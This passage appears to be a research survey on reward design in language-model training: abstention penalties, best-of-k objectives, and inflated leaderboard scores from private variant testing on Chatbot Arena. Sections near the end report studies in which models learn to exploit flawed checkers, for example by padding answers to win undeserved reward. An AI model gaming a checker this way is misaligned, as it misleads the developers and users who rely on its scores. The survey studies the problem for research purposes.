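A penalty can also train a model to stop answering. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point, before the rate fell back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model less willing to answer even the questions it usually gets right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of its training questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and it gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 3 for an error. It then gains an average of 0.8 points on each easy question it answers and loses 2.2 on each hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by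 answering everything averages −0.7, and it can improve quickly by becoming less willing to answer questions in general. If its willingness depends on features that all questions share, training will reduce it for the easy questions too.

Once the model rarely answers, it rarely collects the rewards that would teach it to answer again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which ought to pull it back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens along with the reward signal. If the model answers with probability a, both forces contain the factor

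a(1 − a)

which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative number toward zero, so anyone watching the training curve sees an improvement.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 on 500 separate questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and recovered only after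 more than 6,000 steps.

Group-relative training adds another distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 3 or 100. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are rare, training therefore acts as if the penalty were 1 and encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, even if the developer set a penalty of 9 to get a threshold of 0.9.

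The success of *TruthRL* is consistent with this theory. Its penalty was 1, so the distortion changed nothing, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. Gao and colleagues found that the same reward often leads to what they call an "abstention trap". Groups with only errors and abstentions all push the model toward abstaining, and early in training they outnumber the other groups that affect abstention. After Gao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using this reward, it abstained on 83% of Natural Questions, compared with about half after Wei and colleagues trained the same model.

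KARL avoids the trap by training first with a partly right-or-wrong reward, then applying its own reward to every question. However, its own reward does not implement a chosen confidence threshold for answering. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight independent attempts contains at least one correct answer 83% of the time. In those groups, KARL's reward penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer, although a user who wants a threshold of 0.75 would prefer the model to abstain. Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every training question, rewarding it for accurate stated confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

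### Whether grading is to blame

One objection is that a benchmark score is not a training reward, since publishing a score doesn't change a model's parameters. OpenAI acknowledges in its own article that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations do influence which models developers build and release. Ravikumar also distinguishes the training reward from how developers select models using benchmark results, and expects a change in benchmark scoring to affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions.

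But the standard reward for training reasoning models has the same right-or-wrong form as the benchmark score. Experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues show directly that such rewards eliminate abstention. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

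There is weaker evidence that leaderboards themselves lead developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so developers do not base every decision on accuracy scores.

Another objection is that models make errors before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues agree, and devote much of their paper to errors from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that such errors arise even if every statement in the text is true. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of sorting an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting by accepting those with a high enough probability. If there are far more possible false statements than true ones, and the model's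 probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, its rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

Birthdays illustrate the problem because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining leaves the model without some facts but able to produce plausible falsehoods, and later training does not teach it to say "I don't know" instead because the grading rewards guessing.

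A penalty can only prevent errors when the model has some uncertainty about its answer. If a model assigns a 90% probability to being right but the true figure is 40%, answering under a penalty of 3 appears to be worth 0.6 points but actually earns −1.4 on average. Better calibration would correct the overconfidence, while a larger penalty would deter the answer only if it exceeded 9.

### Tests that now penalise errors

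Some newer evaluations penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many fields that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Ravikumar reports that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero in 2025. The others would have scored at least as well by abstaining on every question. Newer models may do better.

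Other tests measure abstention without penalizing errors. AbstentionBench counts how often models decline questions they should not answer, and a live leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues launched in 2025 shows how often each model hedges alongside its accuracy. A developer who wants the top accuracy score on such a leaderboard still gains when the model guesses, although readers can now see that it is guessing.

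A fixed penalty of 1 also suits only users who want a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points on AA-Omniscience, but averages −0.6 for a user who loses 3 points from an error. Open-rubric evaluation could cover both cases by stating different confidence thresholds, but in the *Nature* case study even frontier models did not follow the stricter thresholds well enough to score better than always abstaining.

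## Training a model on the best of several attempts

The error penalties discussed so far suit a user who receives one answer and acts on it. A programmer with reliable tests can instead ask a model for ten programs, run them all and keep one that works.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) describes max@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts, as the extension of pass@k to graded scores.

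Suppose a steady method always scores 0.6 on a task. A risky method scores 1 with a probability of 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise, so it averages only 0.44. With k attempts, the risky method's best score averages

1 − 0.8 × 0.7^k

which is 0.61 for two attempts and 0.81 for four. The steady method stays at 0.60, so training on max@4 favours the risky one.

### An objective that pays for variance

A designer can also reward variance directly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train models to maximise

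J = (1/β)·log E[exp(β·r)]

where r is the reward for one answer and β sets the taste for risk. The exponential is a convex function of the reward, and the logarithm only returns the result to the original scale. For small β,

J ≈ E[r] + (β/2)·Var(r)

so the objective is the average reward plus a bonus for variance. As β grows, J approaches the highest reward the model can produce. A negative β would penalise variance instead.

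The risky method's J is 0.51 at β = 1, 0.59 at β = 2 and 0.72 at β = 4. It exceeds the steady method's J of 0.60 once β passes about 2.1.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and graded rewards

If an answer can only be right or wrong, neither objective gives the model a reason to prefer a worse answer to any one prompt. With p as the probability of a correct answer,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

which rises with p for every k. The exponential objective also rises with p. A model that is right 30% of the time beats one that is right 20% of the time, whether the user takes one attempt or a hundred.

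Raising k changes how much weight training gives to each prompt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that pass@k training multiplies the ordinary update for a prompt by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. This factor is k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, it is 3.8 if the model solves the prompt 10% of the time and 0.06 if the model solves it half the time.

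This shift toward hard prompts can lower the average pass@1 over a whole set of prompts. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model's pass@1 and pass@4 are both 50%. The second model's pass@1 is 40%, but its pass@4 is 87%. Because pass@k is a concave function of p, it favours success spread evenly over the prompts.

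With graded rewards, max@k can favour a method with a lower average score even on a single prompt, as it does with the steady and risky methods. Whether the user loses anything depends on what the score measures. If it is the share of tests a program passes, and the user needs a program that passes them all, the risky method is better even for a single attempt, because it produces such a program 30% of the time and the steady method never does. If the score is the share of parcels a delivery plan delivers on time, the steady method, with its higher average, is better for a single attempt.

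### How ordinary training can hurt repeated sampling

Researchers turned to these objectives partly because ordinary training can make a model less likely to solve a problem when it has many attempts. Bagirov and colleagues at JetBrains used group-relative training on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model. The share of programming-contest problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

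*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains such losses by treating a language model as a mix of strategies that all prompts share. It proves that once the strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. Suppose one strategy solves only the nine easy problems in a set of ten, another solves only the hard one, and the model uses them 70% and 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 66%, and its pass@16 is almost 100%. Training that eliminates the second strategy raises pass@1 to 90% but lowers pass@16 to 90%.

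Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a model can also lose rare correct answers because they seldom appear in training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only about 8% of the time. Training on the other groups does nothing to preserve the correct answer, which may disappear as the model learns from other problems.

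Training does not always cause such losses. In one run reported in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), ordinary group-relative training improved a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at every number of attempts tested. Its success rate on mathematics problems rose from 19% to 43% with one attempt and from 63% to 69% with 32. The gain was much smaller with 32 attempts, so the original model might still catch up if both were given more.

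Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that ordinary group-relative training also has a curved objective. Because it divides by the standard deviation, it maximises approximately 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. This function is concave below p = 0.5 and convex above it. The objective is therefore higher when a model solves one problem 100% of the time and another 50% of the time than when it solves both 75% of the time, although the average is the same.

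### Giving credit to individual answers

The simplest way to train on max@k is to sample sets of k answers and give every answer in a set the reward of the best one. A bad answer then receives full credit whenever it shares a set with a good one, a flaw that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. The undeserved credit averages out over many samples, but it slows learning. In their tests, the simple method performed worse as k rose from 2 to 8.

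RSPO instead credits each answer with its marginal contribution, the average amount by which it would raise the best score among k − 1 other answers. MaxPO, which Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) present in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, starts from the same quantity but subtracts a baseline so that the credits in each group add up to zero.

The table shows the credit each method gives to each answer in a group of four that score 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and answers with negative credit less likely. The ordinary credit is each answer's score minus the group's average, before any division by the standard deviation.

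| Score of the answer | Ordinary training | Exponential objective, β = 4 | Marginal contribution, k = 2 | MaxPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.13 |

Ordinary training neither encourages nor discourages the answers that score 0.6, because they match the group's average. The exponential objective and MaxPO both discourage those answers, and both discourage the worst answer less than ordinary training does. MaxPO discourages the worst answer and the answers that score 0.6 equally.

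Marginal contributions are never negative. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because negative credits can destabilise training, but later evidence favours subtracting a baseline. Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with an earlier method that uses marginal contributions alone. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MaxPO reduced an estimate of the noise in the updates by 77%. It also improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

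Bagirov and colleagues had already found a similar difference on five coding benchmarks. With 128 attempts, a version that subtracted the mean beat the earlier method on all five, although it also rescaled the credits. Jiang and colleagues likewise blame the lack of negative credits for the earlier method's poor results in their tests, because without them the model's answers quickly lost variety.

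### Gains and losses at one attempt and at many

Jiang and colleagues built the exponential objective into group-relative training and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Bagirov and colleagues trained on max@k for programming, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Their version is off-policy, so it can reuse answers from a slightly older state of the model. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pass@8 for mathematics problems.

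In the table, the first number in each pair comes from ordinary group-relative training and the second from risk-seeking training. The last row instead compares the model before and after pass@8 training.

| Study | Model and tasks | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 21.4% to 21.3% | 37.5% to 42.0% (32 attempts) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 26.6% to 28.6% | 45.3% to 48.3% (32 attempts) |
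| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 27.7% to 30.3% | 48.1% to 53.1% (32 attempts) |
| Bagirov and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, CodeContests | 40.1% to 37.0% | 70.1% to 71.8% (128 attempts) |
| Bagirov and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 34.3% to 33.8% | 60.8% to 61.6% (128 attempts) |
| Barakat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, mathematics | 70.1% to 67.7% | 83.8% to 85.5% (8 attempts) |

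Performance with many attempts improved in every row, but the effect on a single attempt varied. Jiang and colleagues attribute the single-attempt gains to better exploration. They illustrate this with a learner that chooses among 100 actions and starts near one with a reward of 0.6, while a distant action has a reward of 1. Ordinary training settled on the nearby action, but training with β of 4 or more found the better one. They also prove that raising β too far slows progress toward the best action.

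The mathematics answers were scored only as right or wrong, so the exponential objective changed only the weight of each prompt. With β = 2 and one correct answer in a group of eight, the objective multiplies every credit in the group by about 1.8. With seven correct answers, it multiplies them by about 0.5, so training does less to correct occasional mistakes on easy problems.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fit this pattern. On 8% of the test problems, the success rate rose from zero under ordinary training to as much as 40%, while the reverse happened on 3%. But on another 3%, a perfect success rate fell to between 60% and 100%, and only 1% rose from that range to a perfect rate.

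Longer ordinary training might produce some of the gain that max@k training produces on LiveCodeBench. Bagirov and colleagues trained on max@k for one pass through the data and reached 61.6% with 128 attempts. Four passes of ordinary training reached 62.7% with the same number of attempts.

Rewarding only programs that passed every test also worked poorly. With ordinary training, this reward lowered pass@1 on the contest problems from 21.1% to 9.2%, whereas the graded reward raised it to 25.7%. A graded reward lets the model learn from partly correct programs, but it also means that average and best scores on a single prompt can trade off against each other.

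Barakat and colleagues explain how pass@k training can hurt single attempts even when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one problem may harm another. Pass@k training gives hard problems more weight, and if those problems tend to conflict with the rest, the overall update can lower pass@1.

They measured these conflicts in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. With pass@k weights, 29 problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time outweighed 627 that it solved more than 85% of the time, and the combined update pointed toward lower pass@1. They had left out problems of medium difficulty, which makes a conflict easier to find. The pass@8 result in the table is better evidence because it comes from an unfiltered test set and five separate training runs. The conflict appeared early in training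 and persisted as pass@1 fell.

### Attempts made one after another

An agent that sees the result of each attempt before making the next can choose when to take a risk. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with two attempts. A safe action almost always earns 0.5, and a risky one earns 1 with 25% probability. Both earn 0 otherwise.

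If the safe action works 90% of the time, it is the better choice for a single attempt, averaging 0.45 against 0.25 for the risky action. An agent that must plan two attempts in advance does best by using each action once, which gives an average best result of 0.588. It can raise this to 0.608 by trying the safe action first and taking the risk only if the safe action works. After a success, a failed gamble does not lower the final result because the 0.5 still counts. The earlier result limits the agent's losses, much as limited liability does for a firm's owners.

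Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only its current situation, its running total in the current attempt, and the best result so far. In some problems with many attempts, adapting to earlier results improves the expected best result by about 24% over the best plan that ignores them. But learning a good strategy takes about k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. A tiny difference in the chance of a rare success matters little in one attempt but adds up over many, so the learner has to estimate that chance more precisely.

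### Searching for one good solution

Risk-seeking training is most clearly justified when the goal is discovery. In an early example, Petersen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to do symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. They trained it on only the best few percent of the formulas it generated, because they needed just one good formula.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a language model with the exponential objective while it works on a single open problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps and costs about $500 per problem. It often starts new attempts from the best solutions found so far. The researchers keep the best solution and don't use the trained model again, so the model's average performance doesn't matter to them.

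Using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the method improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. Its fastest program for a graphics-chip competition ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. These results come from the whole method, including the reuse of earlier solutions, so they do not show how much the objective contributed.

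The researchers found no single value of β that worked well for every problem. A large β made early training unstable, while a small one gave too little credit to the tiny improvements that remained later. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes their solution, which resets β for each starting point so that the weights on the attempts are as concentrated as if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

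*CURIO* (2026) warns that favouring high scores too strongly, by using a large β, may also reduce exploration of ideas that score poorly at first but could lead to something better. Its method adds a bonus for steps that are hard to predict.

### When the risk becomes excessive

Training on the best of several attempts can produce excessive risk if the user makes only one attempt. Barakat and colleagues point out that in many applications, repeated attempts are impractical or there is no reliable checker for every prompt. A user who took single answers from their pass@8 model would have lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to do best when the k used in training matched the number of attempts in the test. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts users will make therefore has to choose a k that will probably suit some users less well than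 others.

Max@k also ignores the harm done by attempts that the user discards. Suppose the risky method from the start of this section does 0.1 of harm to the user every time it scores 0.2. Four attempts then do an average of 0.28 of harm, which lowers the net result from 0.81 to 0.53, below the steady method's 0.60. The problem is worse for an agent that acts in the world, since nobody can take back an email it has sent or restore a file it has deleted if there is no backup.

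Even when the attempts themselves are harmless, picking the one with the highest score is a problem if the checker makes mistakes, because it tends to select answers whose errors are in their favour. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the checker's scores contain normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will overstate the quality of its answer by about 2.5 points on average.

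Training on max@k can then teach a model to produce answers that the checker sometimes overrates. Suppose a type of answer is always worth 0.2 to the user, but the checker mistakenly gives one in ten of them a score of 1. These answers get an average score of 0.28, so ordinary training prefers an honest 0.6. Their expected best score, however, is

1 − 0.8 × 0.9^k

which exceeds 0.6 once k reaches 7. A model trained on max@7 would switch to the overrated type, and the user would always receive an answer worth 0.2. Ordinary training would make the same mistake only if the checker overrated more than half of these answers.

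Ordinary training can exploit a flawed checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several weakened checkers and scored every answer with an exact one. When a weakened checker was too generous, the model learned to gain reward by padding its answers, and the problem was not visible in that checker's own scores. Training on the exact scores instead raised performance on new tasks from 0.73 to an average of 0.87.

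That experiment used ordinary group-relative training, so it does not show that max@k makes the problem worse. Takashiro and colleagues list noisy rewards among the conditions that still need testing. A direct test would train copies of one model against the same flawed checker with different values of k, then use an exact checker to compare their answers.

Adding a more accurate check after training would not fully solve the problem in the example. The check could reject the overrated answers, but the model would no longer produce the ones worth 0.6. The developer would have to correct the scores during training by running the more accurate check on every attempt, or at least on those with the highest scores.

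## Leaderboards that show only a developer's best variant

A developer can also choose the best of several versions, or variants, of a whole model. Late in training, it usually has several that differ in their data or settings. If it tests k variants privately on a leaderboard and publishes only the top scorer, its public score is the maximum of k scores. The low scores stay private, so a wider spread among the variants raises the published score.

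### The expected maximum

Suppose the variants' scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest score then averages

μ + eₖ·σ

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in standard deviations (eₖ) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

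Suppose one developer has a reliable method, whose variants average 1300 with a standard deviation of 5, and another has an erratic method, whose variants average 1290 with a standard deviation of 20. If each tests 27 variants, the erratic method's best scores about 1330 and the reliable method's about 1310, even though the erratic method's average variant is worse. With two variants each, the reliable method still leads, 1303 to 1301, but with three or more the erratic method leads.

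Variants of one model share most of their training, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the gain shrinks to

eₖ·σ·√(1 − r)

because selection cannot exploit the part of the score that all the variants share. With 27 variants and a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves and the erratic method leads by only 1310 to 1305. At 0.9 the two methods are about level at 1303. A developer who wants a high maximum therefore has a reason to make its variants differ from each other, as well as to make them erratic.

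### Better models and luckier scores

Scores differ partly because some variants are better and partly because every measurement contains noise. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and s that of the noise. On average, a share of the gain equal to

τ²/(τ² + s²)

is a real improvement, and the rest is luck. If the erratic method's spread of 20 combines a true spread of 12 with noise of 16, about 14 of the 40 points it gains are real. The published score is 1330, but the model is worth about 1304. If the whole spread were noise, the model would be worth 1290, less than a typical variant from the reliable developer.

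However, a leaderboard that tests everyone in the same way adds roughly the same noise to every score, so a developer mainly controls how much its variants differ in true quality. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 for both developers, the reliable developer's gain from showing only its best variant is all luck, and that model's true score is 1300. The erratic developer's best variant has a true score of about 1328, so its users are better off. Testing many varied models can therefore be a sensible way to find a good one, as it is when searching for a single good formula or proof.

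The risk is excessive if the variants differ mainly in a trait that raises the score without helping users, such as a chatty style that wins votes in short comparisons. It can also be excessive if the developer can choose how noisy the measurement is.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between two models' scores to predict how often one will beat the other. A model with a 40-point lead is expected to win about 56% of comparisons.

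Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million comparisons. From comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

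Meta also entered a model that differed from the one people could download. The site's operators called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They promised to test the downloadable version too.

Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but could not see their scores, so they estimated the benefit of selection by simulation. Their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. With independent normal scores, these would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the estimated gain depends heavily on the assumed spread. In a second simulation, a developer with weaker models on average outranked a stronger one by testing several variants while the stronger developer submitted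 only one.

They also ran two tests on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so identical copies would typically score about 12 points apart by chance, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably a real difference.

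Arena replied that the simulated spread was arbitrary, that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer could test variants privately. It estimated the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that this estimate comes from simulated copies of one model, so it measures only the gain from luck. The note considers finding the best of several truly different variants part of a benchmark's job.

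Arena had first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it left out the paper's point that, under this rule, a developer can still wait for the results and release whichever variant scored highest.

### How much luck adds

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the gain from luck by multiplying eₖ by the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The study used 4,676 Arena comparisons and had AI models judge the same answers. The table shows the expected gain in points from publishing the best of 27 variants.

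| How the leaderboard judges answers | With a median of 163 comparisons per model | Projected to 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average over three AI judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The projection for human votes agrees with Arena's estimate. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 27 variants would give a gain of 10. When each model has thousands of human votes, luck adds far less than the 50 or 100 points that Singh and colleagues found in their simulation.

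Ten points can still matter for rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model won 58% of comparisons with the model ranked 20th. That is a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so gaining 10 points by luck could move a model up about three places.

Extra votes do little to correct an AI judge's preferences or the effect of its prompt, so the gain with a single judge stays at 41 points. This figure applies to a developer who can choose the judge and prompt, such as one that runs the benchmark itself. If an organiser fixes both for everyone, identical copies share the judge's error, and a developer cannot exploit it by choosing among them.

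### Whether developers seek variance

The calculations and experiments show that selection inflates scores, and the audit shows that some developers test enough variants to benefit. The claim that developers respond by choosing more erratic training methods is inferred from the incentive. Singh and colleagues expect developers to make their variants more diverse to learn more from Arena's users, but did not observe them doing so.

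They also point to quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. Google could not have developed a new model from scratch that quickly, so it was probably testing several at once. The timing does not show how much those models varied.

Developers can also collect users' prompts through their private variants and train on them. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer might therefore test many similar variants just for the data, so a large number of variants doesn't prove that it wants variance.

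Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that developers improved more in categories where they lagged behind their competitors. They used data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The finding is evidence about which skills developers improve, but it doesn't show how variable their methods are. A direct test would compare the spread among variants before and after a limit on private testing, which would require developers' private records.

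### Leads too small to support a ranking

Fixed benchmarks are different because all variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores are correlated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asked how many hidden variants a developer would need to have tested before luck could plausibly explain a published lead. With 27 correlated variants, the lead needed to make luck implausible is as large as it would be with 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the strength of the correlation.

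They examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The models in these pairs may still differ in quality, but the benchmarks have too few questions to show which is better.

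Messing found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. The published confidence intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After Messing accounted for the choice of questions and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

Yang and Chen plot a sensitivity curve for each of the few leads large enough to be worth testing. The curve shows the largest number of hidden variants the developer could have tested with the lead still supported, at each assumed minimum correlation. For the top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors, that limit is 13 to 17 variants at correlations between 0.42 and 0.56, and it reaches 27 only if the correlation is at least 0.69. The third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 standard errors loses support if the developer tested just three variants. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked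 model's lead of 3.01 standard errors is still supported at 27 variants under every adjustment they report.

The correlation is hard to estimate, even for models that researchers can examine. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. Across individual answers, the correlation was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the smaller mathematics test caused about 91% of the noise in the combined score. The correlation between the combined scores was only 0.46. At that correlation, choosing the best of 27 variants would gain 1.5 standard deviations instead of 0.6.

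The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole general-knowledge subjects, rather than individual questions, as the random sample. An outsider who cannot see the variants has even less information, so a sensitivity curve can show what a claim depends on but not whether it is true.

### Fresh votes, disclosure and caps

The simplest way to remove luck from a model's score is to test the released model on new data. Hays and colleagues point out that developers gain nothing from lucky private tests if the platform leaves those votes out of the public ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after release. If the old votes remain in the score, an equal number of new ones would halve the effect of luck rather than remove it.

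Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a developer who wants a public score before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. This requirement addresses what happened with Llama 4. Developers may still test several variants privately, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with them. Arena now also shows each rank with the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

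Fresh votes don't correct for a style that pleases voters without helping users, because new voters will like it too. An organiser would have to change what the leaderboard measures.

Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests and limit each developer to, for example, three at a time. With three independent variants, the expected gain falls from 2.0 to 0.85 standard deviations. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three, so the limit would have to cover the total. Publishing every score would let readers see how far the best variant scored above the developer's others, though some developers might then stop testing unfinished models on the site.

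Yang and Chen suggest that organisers ask each developer for the number of variants it tested and a record showing that it fixed the list of variants before seeing any results. A declared number alone is hard to verify, and their method does not cover variants that a developer builds in response to leaderboard feedback.

Averaging over judges and prompts reduces the gain from luck in Messing's projection from 41 points to 7. It requires 15 judgments per comparison instead of one, and it does not remove bias that the judges share.

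Even if developers published every variant, luck would still inflate the top score, because the model that ranks first on a long list has usually been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting scores for this effect and grouping models into tiers when the data cannot separate them. It notes that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose 13 times in 2025. A correction based only on published scores cannot account for unpublished variants.

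### The Ladder rule

A developer that keeps adjusting its model after each result can gradually fit it to the test. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a rule to limit this in machine-learning competitions with a fixed, hidden test set. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an entrant's best score is 80%. A new version that scores 80.6% still appears as 80%, so the entrant cannot tell whether the change helped and cannot build on many small, lucky gains. Blum and Hardt report that the rule withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle contest.

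An entrant can weaken the rule by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Guarding against someone with 27 accounts instead of one therefore takes about 27 times as much test data, and halving the permitted error takes eight times as much. Private variants under separate code names could have the same effect. The rule also accepts a single lucky jump in score that exceeds the margin.

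### Entering copies of the same model

Developers can exploit luck without private testing by publicly entering several copies of one model. Each copy gets its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a high rank. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

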